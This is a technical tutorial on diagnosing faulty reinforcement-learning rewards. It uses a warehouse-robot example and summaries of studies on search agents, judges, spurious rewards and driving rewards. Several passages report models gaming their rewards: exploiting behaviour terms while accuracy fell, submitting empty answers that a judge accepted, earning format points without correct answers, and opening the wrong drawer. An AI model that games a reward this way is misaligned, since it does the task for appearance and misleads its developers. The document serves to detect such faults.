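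For the robot, the metric could be a short function that reads the log of each trip:

```
def task_metrics(log):
    return {
        "arrived":     log.shelf_barcode_scanned,
        "contacts":    sum(log.bumper_pressed),
        "hardest_hit": max(log.acceleration),
        "energy":      log.battery_start - log.battery_end,
    }
```

This function uses the raw bumper signal. If it averaged the reward code's `contact_penalty` variable instead, it could inherit the error it is supposed to find.

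Where possible, the metric should also use a sensor that the reward doesn't. A contact count from the same bumper will reveal a wrong sign or weight, but if the bumper breaks, both the reward and the metric will record zero contacts. The MuJoCo contact forces failed in this way, and any metric based on them would have failed too. The accelerometer in the example provides separate evidence of collisions. In a simulator, the metric can use the true positions of objects even when the reward depends on camera images.

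Each measure of success needs to be accompanied by measures of harm and resource use. Combining them into one score would require weights, which the designer could also get wrong. Setting a separate limit for each is safer, such as at least 95% arrivals, at most one contact per trip and at most 40 units of energy. The careful policy meets all three limits, while the trained policy exceeds the contact limit.

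The metric also needs to be measured over enough episodes. For a success rate near 50%, Verma gives a 95% margin of error of ±16.3 percentage points with 36 test cases and ±4.4 with 500.

### Reading the metric beside the return

When the return rises, the metric can do one of three things:

| Task metrics | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Success rises and harm stays low | The reward is working so far |
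| No improvement | The policy is earning reward from something other than the task, or the metric has reached its limit |
| Success falls or harm rises | The reward favours behaviour the designer doesn't want |

In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies on errors in automatic grading of language models, Gupta and Joshi (2026) call a stalled metric a plateau and a falling one a divergence. They describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which a faulty checker accepted wrong answers that had a particular feature. With a correct checker, the model reached 85.6% accuracy on arithmetic tasks. When the checker accepted wrong answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When it accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%.

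A task metric can stay flat while the robot is still improving. Once the robot arrives on every trip, its arrival rate can't rise, but the return may keep rising as the robot learns to save energy. Early in training, the arrival rate may stay at zero while the robot learns to drive the first ten metres, so the remaining distance is a useful extra measure. The return and the task metric may also move at different times. In Verma's runs, the training score lagged behind the model's real ability by roughly 50 to 100 steps. Verma advises developers to measure the lag on their own systems before using it to decide when to stop a run.

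The next table applies this to the sign-error run:

| Stage | Coded return | Arrival | Contacts per trip | Contacts per metre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3 | 0% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Midway | 20 | 40% | 3 | 0.25 |
| Trained | 39 | 100% | 6 | 0.3 |
| Leaning | 300 | 0% | 150 | 30 |

A designer who tracked only arrival would see steady improvement until the robot started leaning on racks. Contacts per trip pass the limit of one by the midway stage, which leaves plenty of time to stop the run. Contacts per metre would not give this warning, because they fall by half between the first two stages as the robot drives much further. The designer cares about damage per delivery, so contacts per trip are the better measure.

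The early rise in contacts doesn't prove that the reward is wrong, because even with the correct reward, a robot that has just learned to drive will hit more things than one that barely moves. The later trend is better evidence. Under the intended reward, the careful route earns 11.5 points more than the trained policy's route, so further training should reduce the contacts. Instead, they climb to 150 with the sign error and stay at around six with the weight error. Arrival remains at 100% with the weight error, so nobody could detect that error from arrival, however long the run lasted.

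If the contact count stays at six, the cause could still be the contact weight, clipping or a learning algorithm that fails to find the careful route.

### A reward of 0.50 while accuracy fell

The tool-using model in Verma's book, whose accuracy fell while its reward reached about 0.50, was a search agent with 4 billion parameters that looked up evidence to answer factual questions. It is an example of what happens when designers move their metrics into the reward. Verma noticed that two agents could be equally accurate even though one searched for evidence and the other answered from memory. To tell them apart, Verma measured how well the retrieved text supported the answers, how many searches the agent made and whether it repeated itself.

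These measures then became reward terms, added to a score for word overlap with the correct answer. By step 1000, the retrieved text supported about 88% of the agent's answers, and the agent made about one search per question. Both figures looked good, but accuracy on held-out questions, which was not part of the reward, revealed a problem. Because the agent was now rewarded for the behaviour measures, high values no longer showed that it was answering well.

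This is one developer's account of one project, and the strength of the evidence depends on how many questions were tested. Verma's early tests used about 36 questions per dataset, and the book's main comparison covers six datasets. If that comparison also used about 36 questions per dataset, the fall from 26.8% to 19.9% would be about 1.7 times its standard error, which is suggestive but not conclusive. With 500 questions per dataset, it would be more than six times the standard error.

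Verma's repair was to make the behaviour terms depend on correctness:

reward = F1 + F1 · σ(F1) · (behaviour terms)

Here F1 is the word-overlap score, from 0 to 1, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The factor in front of the behaviour terms is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. A completely wrong answer therefore gets no reward for good search habits. Verma reports that this stopped the exploitation. However, a separate run with the plain sum performed worse without collapsing, so the sum was probably not the only cause of the original failure.

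### Using the mismatch to revise the reward

Wang and colleagues, who described the DoorKey agent that walked in circles, also tested whether a task metric could help repair such rewards. Their system works as follows:

1. A language model reads a description of the task and writes a reward function.
2. An agent trains on that reward for a short trial of 500 episodes.
3. The program compares the average reward with the success rate. If the reward is above 0.5 and fewer than 20% of episodes succeed, it warns that the agent may be collecting reward without completing the task. If both are below 0.1, it warns that the added rewards may be too weak.
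4. The language model receives its old code, the measurements and any warnings, and writes a new version.
5. After at most three revisions, an agent trains on the final reward for 3,000 episodes.

The experiments varied how much information the language model received when it revised the reward. The table shows average success rates over nine or ten runs on DoorKey-8×8 and on KeyCorridor, another grid world:

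| Information for the revision | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| None (first reward, no revision) | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Measurements only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Measurements and a general list of common faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Measurements, list and specific warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

Revision can help, but this experiment doesn't show that the specific warnings caused the improvement. Results varied so much between runs that the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. The general list of faults accounts for much of the improvement, especially on KeyCorridor, where the measurements alone didn't help.

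Other tests weaken the case further. In a smaller experiment with three runs per condition, removing the warning about high reward and low success raised KeyCorridor's success rate from 71% to 100%, which suggests that false alarms had led the language model to damage rewards that worked. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with three language models, this time giving the same general guidance to the model that wrote only one version. None of the six differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On LavaGap, where the agent must cross a room without touching lava, revision raised success from 38.2% to 54.4%, but agents with no added rewards reached 64.4%.

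The rule can flag a policy that is making useful progress. Under the correct reward, an early warehouse robot policy that drives five metres without contact and uses 10 units of energy earns 4 points but never arrives, so the rule would flag it. The threshold of 0.5 also depends on the reward's scale, which is arbitrary. Anyone using the rule should therefore look at how the two curves change over time. Longer trials may also help. KeyCorridor agents succeeded 40% of the time in 500-episode trials and 100% of the time in 800-episode trials, though again with only three runs each.

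### When success and harm rise together

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *CriticHack* that a rising success rate can hide a growing fault. They trained a robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, with a reward from Robometer, a neural network that judges from camera images whether a robot has carried out an instruction. They sorted each attempt into success, opening the wrong drawer, or some other failure, using the simulator's record of the drawers' positions, which Robometer doesn't see. For comparison, they trained the same policy on a reward for actually completing the task.

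Adding the changes they report to the starting rates gives these results:

| Policy | Success | Wrong drawer | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% | 68.7% |
| Trained on Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 47.6% |
| Trained on task completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 53.2% |

Robometer training raised success by about ten points, but the robot also opened the wrong drawer much more often. A second reward model had the same effect. Someone who tracked only success would miss the wrong-drawer errors and might approve the Robometer policy. On a physical robot, the wrong-drawer rate rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after Robometer training, while success rose from 10.8% to 17.5%.

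Most of the original failures achieved very little and scored poorly. Opening the wrong drawer looked like progress, so it scored well above a typical attempt. Training therefore made both successes and wrong-drawer attempts more common, and low-scoring failures less common. Robometer's overall accuracy did not reveal this problem. When Luo and colleagues paired a random success with a random failure, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, that figure fell to 54%, close to chance. A hand-written reward for opening any drawer would have the same fault.

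A narrow definition of harm can also miss some of it. Luo and colleagues counted an attempt as a wrong-drawer failure only if the robot opened the wrong drawer and not the right one, so an attempt that opened both counted as a success. When they counted every attempt in which the wrong drawer opened, the increase was 15.7 points instead of 10.9. For the warehouse robot, the equivalent mistake would be to count contacts only on trips that never reach the shelf.

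Luo and colleagues could measure this harm because they knew to look for it. A designer who hadn't thought of the wrong drawer would have counted those attempts as "other failure" and could have missed the harm, because the failure rate fell both without them (from 68.7% to 47.6%) and with them (from 82.8% to 72.6%). Reading a random sample of failures before choosing the categories would help.

### When the metric improves despite a wrong reward

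A true metric can also rise when the reward is plainly wrong. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, a separate set of 500 problems. Before training, the model answered 49.4% of the test problems correctly.

| Reward during training | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
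|---|---|
| Correct answers | +29.1 |
| Selected incorrect answers | +24.1 |
| Random, with a 50% chance of reward | +21.4 |
| An answer in the required box, right or wrong | +13.8 |

A developer who had accidentally rewarded wrong answers would have seen a large, real improvement on the test and had little reason to suspect a mistake. Other model families mostly didn't improve with the random or incorrect rewards, and some got worse.

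The explanation is still disputed. Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping, a feature of the training algorithm that limits how far each update can change the model's probabilities. They argue that clipping favours habits the model already has, such as writing Python code while reasoning, without running it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers before training and over 90% afterwards. Its answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without.

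Another possibility is that the model had seen the test questions during its original training. On AIME 2025, a competition whose questions postdate the models' training data, rewards other than the correct one changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) pursues this explanation by investigating how training on spurious rewards triggers memorised shortcuts inside the Qwen model. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu separately criticise the baseline. They compared the paper's reported scores with official releases and standardised evaluations, and argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat a prompt with a few worked examples.

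Leaked questions can't explain every case. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports similar gains in Llama and QwQ models and concludes that clipping alone provides no useful learning signal. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems to compare two saved copies of the OLMo-2 model, one from the end of general training on web text and one from shortly after a more specialised stage began. Both copies trained on identical stored answers with identical random rewards. When the later copy had written the answers, the earlier copy gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. The rewards contained no information about correctness, so the difference must have come from what each copy had already learned.

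In one of 16 runs, the later copy went from 13.5% to 80.0% using answers written by the earlier copy, but the average gain in that condition was only 4.5 points. A developer who trained several seeds and kept the best could easily credit the gain to a reward that had taught the model nothing.

When a policy starts from a pretrained model, a rising metric is weak evidence that the reward is right. Training the same model several times with random rewards is a useful control. If the metric rises about as much as it does with the real reward, the reward's content probably didn't cause the gain. Shao and colleagues also recommend testing rewards on several model families. The problem is less likely to affect a robot whose policy starts from a randomly initialised network, because the network has no existing skill for training to bring out.

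Even a metric that checks answers perfectly may not measure the ability the designer has in mind. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, Alam and Rastogi (2025) trained models on two kinds of puzzle, each with a single best solution. Scores improved, but often because the models relied more on superficial rules of thumb, not because they had learned new ways to reason.

### Tasks without an agreed metric

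Some tasks have no clear moment of success, such as the two in which Wang and colleagues trained simulated robots to run or hop forward. Because success was undefined, their rule for flagging high reward with low success kept raising false alarms. They replaced it with a check on the trend in the return, which removed one cause of the false alarms but didn't reliably improve the robots' movement. A check based on the return also can't reveal a fault in the reward function, because the return is calculated from that function.

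When success is hard to define, it is often easier to agree on what should not happen. People may disagree about what a natural walk looks like but still agree that the robot shouldn't fall, overheat its motors or slam its joints against their limits. Each of these failures can be counted separately and given its own maximum. A robot that stays within every maximum may still walk badly, but exceeding one is a clear reason to stop.

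For open-ended text, developers often use another language model as a judge, but it may share the faults of the one that supplies the reward. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which nine leading judge models made such similar mistakes that together they were worth only about two independent votes. Simple counts can be more informative than a second judge. In another study they describe, training against a judge collapsed in five of ten runs on maths problems, mostly because the model learned to submit empty answers and the judge accepted them. Counting the empty answers would have revealed this immediately.

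### When designers tune against the metric

A metric can become unreliable even if the learning algorithm never uses it. Suppose the robot's designer tries 20 sets of weights and keeps the one with the highest arrival rate over 50 test trips. If every version has a true arrival rate of 80%, the best of the 20 will score about 90% by luck. Choosing weights this way can also favour those that happen to suit one algorithm, as in the reward overfitting that Booth and colleagues found.

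Verma saw a similar drop after using the small tests to choose among saved copies of the search agent. One copy had scored 66.7% on one dataset and 41.7% on another, but it scored 55.6% and 35.0% on 500 questions from each. The larger tests were also inconsistent. Two evaluations with 500 questions per dataset gave overall averages of 30.8% and 23.1% for what was supposed to be the same model. Verma does not resolve the discrepancy and bases no claims on either average.

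The usual precaution is to keep two sets of test conditions. The designer can use one set of warehouse layouts as often as needed while adjusting the weights, but should save the other for the final policy. If the policy fails on the saved layouts and the designer adjusts the weights again, those layouts have become part of the tuning, and the next final test needs new ones. Recording how many versions the team tried also helps, because a good result is weaker evidence when it is the best of 20 than when it is the best of two.

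Testing in new layouts can't correct a metric that misses some collisions. If the designer raises the contact penalty until the bumper count falls below one per trip, the robot may have learned the careful route, or it may have learned to turn so that it hits the racks with a side that has no bumper. The bumper count would look equally good in both cases, in old layouts and new ones. The accelerometer would still register the collisions, provided the designer had left it out of both the reward and the tuning.

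## Plotting each reward term

A task metric can show that the warehouse robot is hitting more racks while its return rises, but not which part of the reward function is responsible. A per-term plot can identify that part by splitting the return into the points that come from progress, arrival, contacts and energy, and drawing a separate curve for each over training.

### What to log

For each term, the program should record two totals per episode, before any normalisation or clipping changes their size. One is the raw feature in its own unit, such as the number of contacts. The other is the term's contribution in points, after multiplication by the weight.

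The second total has to be the number that the program actually adds to the reward. In the robot's faulty code, the variable `contact_penalty` held −2 for each contact, and a later line subtracted it. A designer who logged that variable would see −2, −6 and −12 as training went on, just as the intended reward would give, and would miss the error. The energy cost, which is correct, would look wrong, because the code stores it as a positive number before subtracting it. Giving every term its final sign and then only adding avoids both problems:

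```
terms = {
    "progress":  1.0 * (old_distance - new_distance),
    "arrival":  10.0 * arrived,
    "contacts": -2.0 * contacts,
    "energy":   -0.1 * energy_used,
}
reward = sum(terms.values())
```

The program can also check that the logged terms add up to the reward that reaches the learning algorithm. This could catch a later line of code that flips a sign, as may have happened in OpenAI's GPT-2 run. It would also catch logging errors like those for Ant, where the logged control cost sometimes included the contact cost.

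Current software makes this kind of logging easy. PyTorch has a component that keeps a running total of each named reward over an episode. If the user doesn't list any names, it tracks only the combined reward. mjlab logs a total for each term automatically and can also record quantities such as contact force as separate metrics.

mjlab divides each term's total by the duration of the episode, which makes runs with different episode lengths comparable but can hide a bonus that accumulates. The robot that circles until time runs out collects four times as much for moving as the robot on a careful trip, but both would have the same logged rate. Plotting the undivided total, or the episode length beside the rate, would show the difference.

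### Signs and ranges written down in advance

Before training, the designer writes down the lowest and highest total that each term can reach in one episode. Suppose the robot's time limit is 160 steps, its motors can use at most 100 units of energy per trip, and no point in the warehouse is more than 50 metres from the shelf.

| Term | Raw total | Contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | −30 to 20 metres | −30 to 20 |
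| Arrival | 0 or 1 | 0 or 10 |
| Contacts | 0 to 160 | −320 to 0 |
| Energy | 0 to 100 units | −10 to 0 |

The program checks each term in every episode against these limits and stops the run if one falls outside them. Checking only the average over many episodes could miss a few impossible values. With the sign error, the untrained robot's first contact adds 2 points to a term that should never exceed zero, so the check would stop the run almost at once. To make sure a contact occurs during the check, the designer can place the simulated robot against a rack and run one step.

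Limits on a term's contribution matter most when the term's raw values don't show whether it is meant as a reward or a penalty. For example, Isaac Lab returns a positive number for a failed episode.

The weight error passes the range check because six contacts now subtract only 0.12 points, which is well within the permitted range. The designer can find the error by dividing the contribution by the raw total, which gives the weight the program is using, −0.12 / 6 = −0.02, and comparing it with the −2 in the design notes. This comparison won't reveal the error if the program reads the expected weight from the same settings file as the reward, or if the designer wrote the same wrong weight in the notes.

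A raw total that never changes should also trigger an automatic warning. A robot moving at random on the ground should register some contact force, so this warning would have caught the MuJoCo contact forces that were always zero.

### Where the robot's gains come from

The next table splits the rise in the robot's return between the untrained and trained policies.

| Term | Intended reward | Sign error | Weight error |
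|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | +18 | +18 | +18 |
| Arrival | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Contacts | −10 | +10 | −0.1 |
| Energy | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Return | +16 | +36 | +25.9 |

With the sign error, a term meant as a penalty supplies 10 of the 36 points gained. That should alarm the designer, though a correct penalty can also contribute a gain when it shrinks. Under the intended reward, the contact term would rise from −12 to 0 if the robot moved from the trained policy to the careful one. The faulty term, by contrast, is positive and rises as the robot hits more racks.

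A plot of contributions alone can therefore mislead. The faulty contact curve rises from 2 to 6, 12 and finally 300, and someone who glances at it and sees the label "contacts" may think the robot is learning to avoid racks. The raw count, which rises from 1 to 150, shows that it isn't.

With the weight error, the contact term has the right sign but accounts for only −0.1 of a 25.9-point change. Beside the progress curve, it looks like a flat line at zero. A robot that hardly ever touched anything would produce the same line, so the raw contact count is again needed to tell the two cases apart. Here, the robot makes six times as many contacts as before training, with almost no effect on the return.

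### Why a large term can have little influence

A term's average size is a poor guide to its influence, because a term that adds the same number of points whatever the robot does can't change which behaviour scores best. Suppose the designer adds 50 points for starting a trip with a full battery, which the robot always does. Ignoring arrival and energy, four trips might score as follows:

| Trip | Battery | Progress | Contacts | Return |
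|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 10 | 0 | 60 |
| B | 50 | 10 | −4 | 56 |
| C | 50 | 20 | 0 | 70 |
| D | 50 | 20 | −4 | 66 |

The battery bonus supplies most of every return but none of the differences between them. A simple measure of how much each term contributes to those differences is its covariance share:

share = Cov(term, return) / Var(return)

The variance in the denominator measures how widely the returns spread around their average. The covariance measures how much the term rises and falls with the return. Because the return is the sum of its terms, the shares add up to 1.

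In the example, the variance of the return is 29. The covariance with the return is 25 for progress, 4 for contacts and 0 for the battery bonus, so their shares of the variance are 86%, 14% and 0%. If the contact weight were a hundred times too small, the contact share would fall below 0.002%.

The share can't replace the sign check, because the contact share would still be 14% if each contact in these four trips added points instead of subtracting them. A negative share means the term tends to fall when the return rises, which is normal for a penalty early in training. Over the robot's first three stages, the contact share is −62% under the intended reward, because contacts increase as the robot learns to drive.

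The Pac-Man agents in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* show that the size of a reward can be a poor guide to its influence on behavior. The game gave 1 point for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill and 20 to 160 for a ghost, and took away 10 for dying. An agent trained with equal weights on all four terms concentrated on normal pills, the least valuable item, because the maze contains so many of them. The researchers had to examine each agent's actions and value estimates over several full games to determine its preferences.

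The covariance share is hard to interpret when terms rise together. In the sign-error run, arrival contributes 0, 4 and 10 points at the first three stages, while contacts contribute 2, 6 and 12. The curves have the same shape, and each term has a share of 28%. The robot might be touching racks because contact is rewarded or because the way to the shelf leads past them, and these averages don't show which. Looking at individual trips may help, since some robots will arrive without touching anything. Retraining with the contact weight set to zero is a more direct test.

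The other problem is that the share depends on which episodes the designer includes. A robot that always takes the careful route never touches a rack, so its contact term doesn't vary and has a share of zero. Yet the contact penalty may be the only reason it takes that route. Including episodes from earlier policies, or some with random actions, restores the variation.

### A format score that rose on its own

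In *QuarkMedSearch*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe a problem that was visible in the separate reward curves but not in the total. They trained a language model to answer difficult medical questions by searching the web. At first, the reward was the sum of a score for a correct answer and a smaller score for putting the answer in the required format.

The format score rose steadily, while the correctness score fluctuated without a clear trend. The model had learned to give an answer, even a wrong one, before it ran out of space, because any well-formatted answer earned points. The developers wanted correct formatting, so the rise in the format score was a warning only because correctness did not rise with it.

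Lin and colleagues then paid for format only when the answer was correct. Their new reward amounts to

R = correct × (0.8 + 0.2 × format)

where both scores are 0 or 1. With this reward, both curves rose. The repair resembles Verma's for the search agent whose accuracy fell, although here the format score can add at most a quarter to the reward for a correct answer.

They blame the original failure on the format score being easier to earn, and report that it happened even though format was only a small part of the reward. A more specific explanation is the way the training algorithm rescales rewards. It samples eight answers to each question, subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose format is worth 0.1 points, all eight answers are wrong, and four have the right format. The rewards are 0.1 and 0, but rescaling turns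 them into +1 and −1. A format weight of 0.001 would give the same result, because format alone determines the update when correctness doesn't vary within the group.

Groups with no correct answers could be common. If the model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, all eight answers will be wrong 43% of the time. Under the repaired reward, eight wrong answers all score zero, so none gains an advantage from its format. A per-term plot averaged over many questions would not show the effect of format within these groups, so with algorithms of this kind it is worth calculating each term's share within groups too.

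The paper compares one training curve for each reward, without repeated runs. This comparison supports the repair in this case, but not the paper's broader claim that reinforcement learning will always exploit the weakest signal in a reward.

### Splitting one decision into terms

Episode totals don't explain why the robot chose one action over another, because they contain nothing about the actions it rejected. Q-values can fill this gap, because they give the expected return after each possible action. If the reward is a sum of terms, each Q-value is a sum as well:

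Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + w₂Q₂(s, a) + … + wₙQₙ(s, a)

Here s is the state, a is the action, and each Qᵢ is the expected future total of one feature, discounted like the return. The equation holds because the reward is linear, as with the episode return. A program can therefore learn a separate value for each term and add these values to choose its actions.

The table applies this to the rack that juts into the robot's path. It shows how many more points the detour earns than driving straight on.

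| Term | Intended reward | Sign error | Weight error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts | +2 | −2 | +0.02 |
| Energy | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | +1.5 | −2.5 | −0.48 |

With either error, the total shows only that the robot prefers to hit the rack. The contact row also shows which error is responsible, because either its sign or its size is wrong.

*Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition* (Erwig, Fern and colleagues, 2018) used separate Q-values to explain a program's choices. In its example, the program received a reward for each fruit it collected and a penalty for lightning. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) developed the comparison of two actions, drawn as a bar chart with one bar per reward term.

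Such a chart becomes hard to read when a reward has ten or more terms, so they also define a shorter explanation, the smallest set of the chosen action's advantages that together outweigh all its disadvantages. If an action leads by 6, 4 and 1 points on three terms and trails by 3 and 2 on two others, the 6-point advantage is enough, because the disadvantages add up to 5.

### Estimates that describe the wrong policy

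The separate values explain a decision only if they all refer to the same future behaviour. An earlier method, Hybrid Reward Architecture, learned each value as though the agent would go on to pursue that term alone. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested it in a small grid world with gold, treasure, a monster and cliffs. In the cell directly below a treasure worth 15 points, the agent should have moved up, but it kept moving right into a wall until time ran out.

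The separate values explained this odd behaviour. Collecting the treasure ends the episode. The program estimated the value for gold as if the agent could stay alive and fetch the gold, and the value for treasure as if the agent could still collect the treasure later. It then added the two values and so overestimated the return from moving right.

Their own method finds the action with the highest total value in the next state, then updates every term's value assuming the agent takes that action. They prove that each term's value converges to the correct one when the program stores the values in a table and tries every action in every state often enough. In the grid world, a neural-network version also came very close to the correct values.

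In the Pac-Man and highway study, bars for each reward term helped people identify an agent's priorities. But the researchers trained their agents with the earlier architecture, so the bars may not have matched the rewards the agents would actually collect. They do report that agents with this architecture learned the highway task about as well as agents trained the ordinary way.

### What developers found with separate values

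Juozapaitis and colleagues also examined agents for Lunar Lander, whose reward includes 100 points for a safe landing, a penalty of 100 for crashing, and several smaller terms that guide the craft towards the pad. The smaller terms almost entirely determined the decisions of agents that landed well, although someone reading the weights would have expected the landing and crash terms to dominate. Even near the ground, where avoiding a crash ought to matter most, the agents' choices depended on speed and distance from the pad.

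MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern with a different method in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They measure a term's influence on a decision by removing the term and calculating how much the next small improvement to the action changes. Since the terms' values add up to the total value, this amounts to measuring how steeply the term's value changes with the action. A term like the battery bonus, whose value is large but nearly the same for every action, has little influence. The measure is never negative, so it can't reveal a wrong sign.

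In Lunar Lander, the terms for position, angle and speed had a large influence throughout training, while several other terms never had much. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that these other terms might be unnecessary or need attention. A designer who had mistyped a weight would have good reason to check them first.

Separate value estimates for each reward term can also expose problems unrelated to the reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues saw very large positive values for a penalty on speed, which should be impossible. The reward was correct, but the optimiser, the part of the program that adjusts the network, had produced small positive estimates early in training, and later updates had amplified them. A designer who finds a value with the wrong sign should therefore check the logged rewards before changing the code, because if the logged penalty is negative, the fault is in the estimate.

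In another task, a simulated two-legged walker had to cross rough ground but stood still early in training. MacGlashan and colleagues found that the penalty for falling had much more influence than the reward for moving forward. They started the penalty at a hundredth of its normal weight and raised it to full weight during training. Over ten runs, the walkers made more progress early on. Because the weight returns to normal, this method avoids permanently cutting a correct penalty to suit one algorithm.

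The drawback of these methods is that the network has to learn several values instead of one. MacGlashan and colleagues' first version performed clearly worse than the standard algorithm across eight benchmark tasks. After two changes to the training procedure, it did as well or slightly better. The researchers caution that the values apply only to the current policy. A designer can immediately recalculate them for a new set of weights, but the recalculated values don't predict what the robot will do after retraining on those weights.

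### Whether people notice the faults

These developers knew their own systems well. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested 124 people with no training in AI. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game and tried to predict which target it would attack. Some saw bars showing the expected reward of each type, some saw maps of the parts of the input that affected the agent's estimates, and others saw both or neither.

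People who saw the bars described the agent's decision-making better than those who didn't (p = 0.012). Only the group that saw both kinds of explanation did significantly better than the group that saw neither. But the group that saw both also made the least accurate predictions at three of the 14 decisions, and some of its members complained that the display was confusing.

The agent's estimates wrongly included large penalties for damaging friendly units, even for actions that attacked an enemy, because the agent had learned them while it was still making random moves. Eight participants noticed the fault, and all eight had seen the bars. This is encouraging evidence that the bars make such faults visible, but most people who saw them didn't mention it.

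*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several later methods that combine separate rewards with other explanations. Neither Anderson and colleagues' study nor the Pac-Man and highway study asked people to find a wrong sign or weight in a reward function. A designer who has written down the expected signs should have an easier task than Anderson and colleagues' participants did, because a program can compare the numbers with those signs.

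### Errors without a curve

Per-term plots show only what is in the reward. If the designer never thought to penalise the robot for blocking an aisle, there is no curve for blocked aisles, and the four existing curves may look perfect. Logging quantities outside the reward helps if someone thinks to measure them. A person who compares whole trips can object to a blocked aisle even if nobody thought of it beforehand.

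## Checking the reward against ranked trajectories

Someone who watches two trips by the warehouse robot can usually tell which was better without knowing the weights. If people agree that trip A was better than trip B, the coded reward should give A the higher return. If it gives B the higher return, either the reward or the people's judgment is wrong.

The test has four steps:

1. Collect trajectories that show varied behaviour, including bad behaviour.
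2. Ask people who understand the task to rank them, without showing them the returns.
3. Run the coded reward function on each recorded trajectory and add up the rewards.
4. Compare the two orders and look at every pair on which they disagree.

None of these steps involves training a policy on the reward, so a designer can run the test before the first training run, and the result doesn't depend on a learning algorithm. Step 3 needs the exact rewards the algorithm will receive, after any clipping or sign change.

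### Pairs that test a sign and pairs that test a weight

A pair of trips that differ in only one feature tests the sign of that feature's weight, and a pair that trades one feature against another tests the ratio of their weights. The table gives the returns for one pair of each kind. All four trips cover 20 metres and reach the shelf.

| Pair of trips | Intended reward | Sign error | Weight error |
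|---|---|---|---|
| No contacts or 3 contacts, both using 30 units of energy | 27 and 21 | 27 and 33 | 27 and 26.94 |
| No contacts and 35 units, or 1 contact and 30 units | 26.5 and 25 | 26.5 and 29 | 26.5 and 26.98 |

The pair with equal energy use exposes the sign error, because the trip with three contacts scores higher than the clean trip. It can't expose the weight error, since any penalty above zero puts the clean trip ahead. The pair that trades a contact against energy exposes either error but doesn't show which one is present.

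Several trades together can narrow down a weight. Suppose a person would accept 15 extra units of energy use to avoid one contact, but not 25. One contact is then as bad as using between 15 and 25 extra units, so if the energy penalty is 0.1 points per unit, the contact penalty should be between 1.5 and 2.5 points.

Pairs can also come from a trained policy. To check whether a reward encourages some bad behaviour, Knox and colleagues suggest taking a trajectory that contains it, changing the trajectory as little as possible to remove it, and comparing the two returns. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole.

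### Eight checks on driving rewards

That suggestion is one of eight checks that Knox and colleagues published in the 2023 journal version of their review of driving research. They applied the checks to 19 papers and examined 10 of the papers closely, usually with help from those papers' authors.

| Check | Problem to look for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Added rewards for how to act, which may change the best policy | 13 of 19 papers clearly added such rewards |
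| Preference order | A higher return for a trajectory that people agree is worse | 7 of 9 rewards |
| Indifference point | More tolerance of risk than people would accept | All 9 rewards |
| Learnable loophole | Bad behaviour in a trained policy that the reward encourages | One example, a racing car that keeps to the middle of the track |
| Missing attribute | An outcome that matters but has no term | All 10 rewards, by the reviewers' own judgement |
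| Redundant attribute | Two terms that measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial and error | Weights adjusted until the agent performs well | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | No full account of the reward, discount factor, step length or end of an episode | 9 of 10 papers |

Knox and colleagues treat a failure on the last three checks as a warning and a failure on any of the others as a fault in the reward. The checks on preference order and indifference points are the most useful for finding wrong weights, because they need only a few returns and some arithmetic.

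For the preference order, they compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Presumably everyone would prefer the parked car. They could not test one of the ten rewards this way because collisions appear to be impossible in its task. Seven of the remaining nine gave the crash a higher return than staying parked.

The CARLA reward is one of the seven. Driving 500 metres adds 500 points and reaching 60 km/h adds 3. Leaving the lane subtracts 2 and total damage subtracts 0.00002, so the crash scores about 501 and the parked car scores 0. This assumes that damage runs from 0 to 1, which is uncertain, but the order would change only if a single crash registered more than 25 million units of damage.

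The same comparison gives a minimum for the penalty. One reward function for driving through a roundabout subtracted 10 points for a collision. Knox and colleagues estimate that a car that crashes halfway still collects 601.5 points, while a parked car loses 50. For staying parked to score higher, the collision penalty would have to exceed 661.5 points, about 66 times its actual size.

These returns are estimates. Knox and colleagues assumed a one-kilometre route where a paper gave no length, and they left out discounting throughout. They expect other reasonable assumptions to give the same overall picture. One of the seven rewards was for a racing video game, where crashing matters less.

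### The crash risk at which a reward is neutral

A reward can rank a crash below staying parked and still make crashes far too cheap. To measure how cheap, Knox and colleagues calculate an indifference point. They imagine a car that completes its trip with probability p and crashes halfway otherwise, and find the p at which driving has the same expected return as staying parked:

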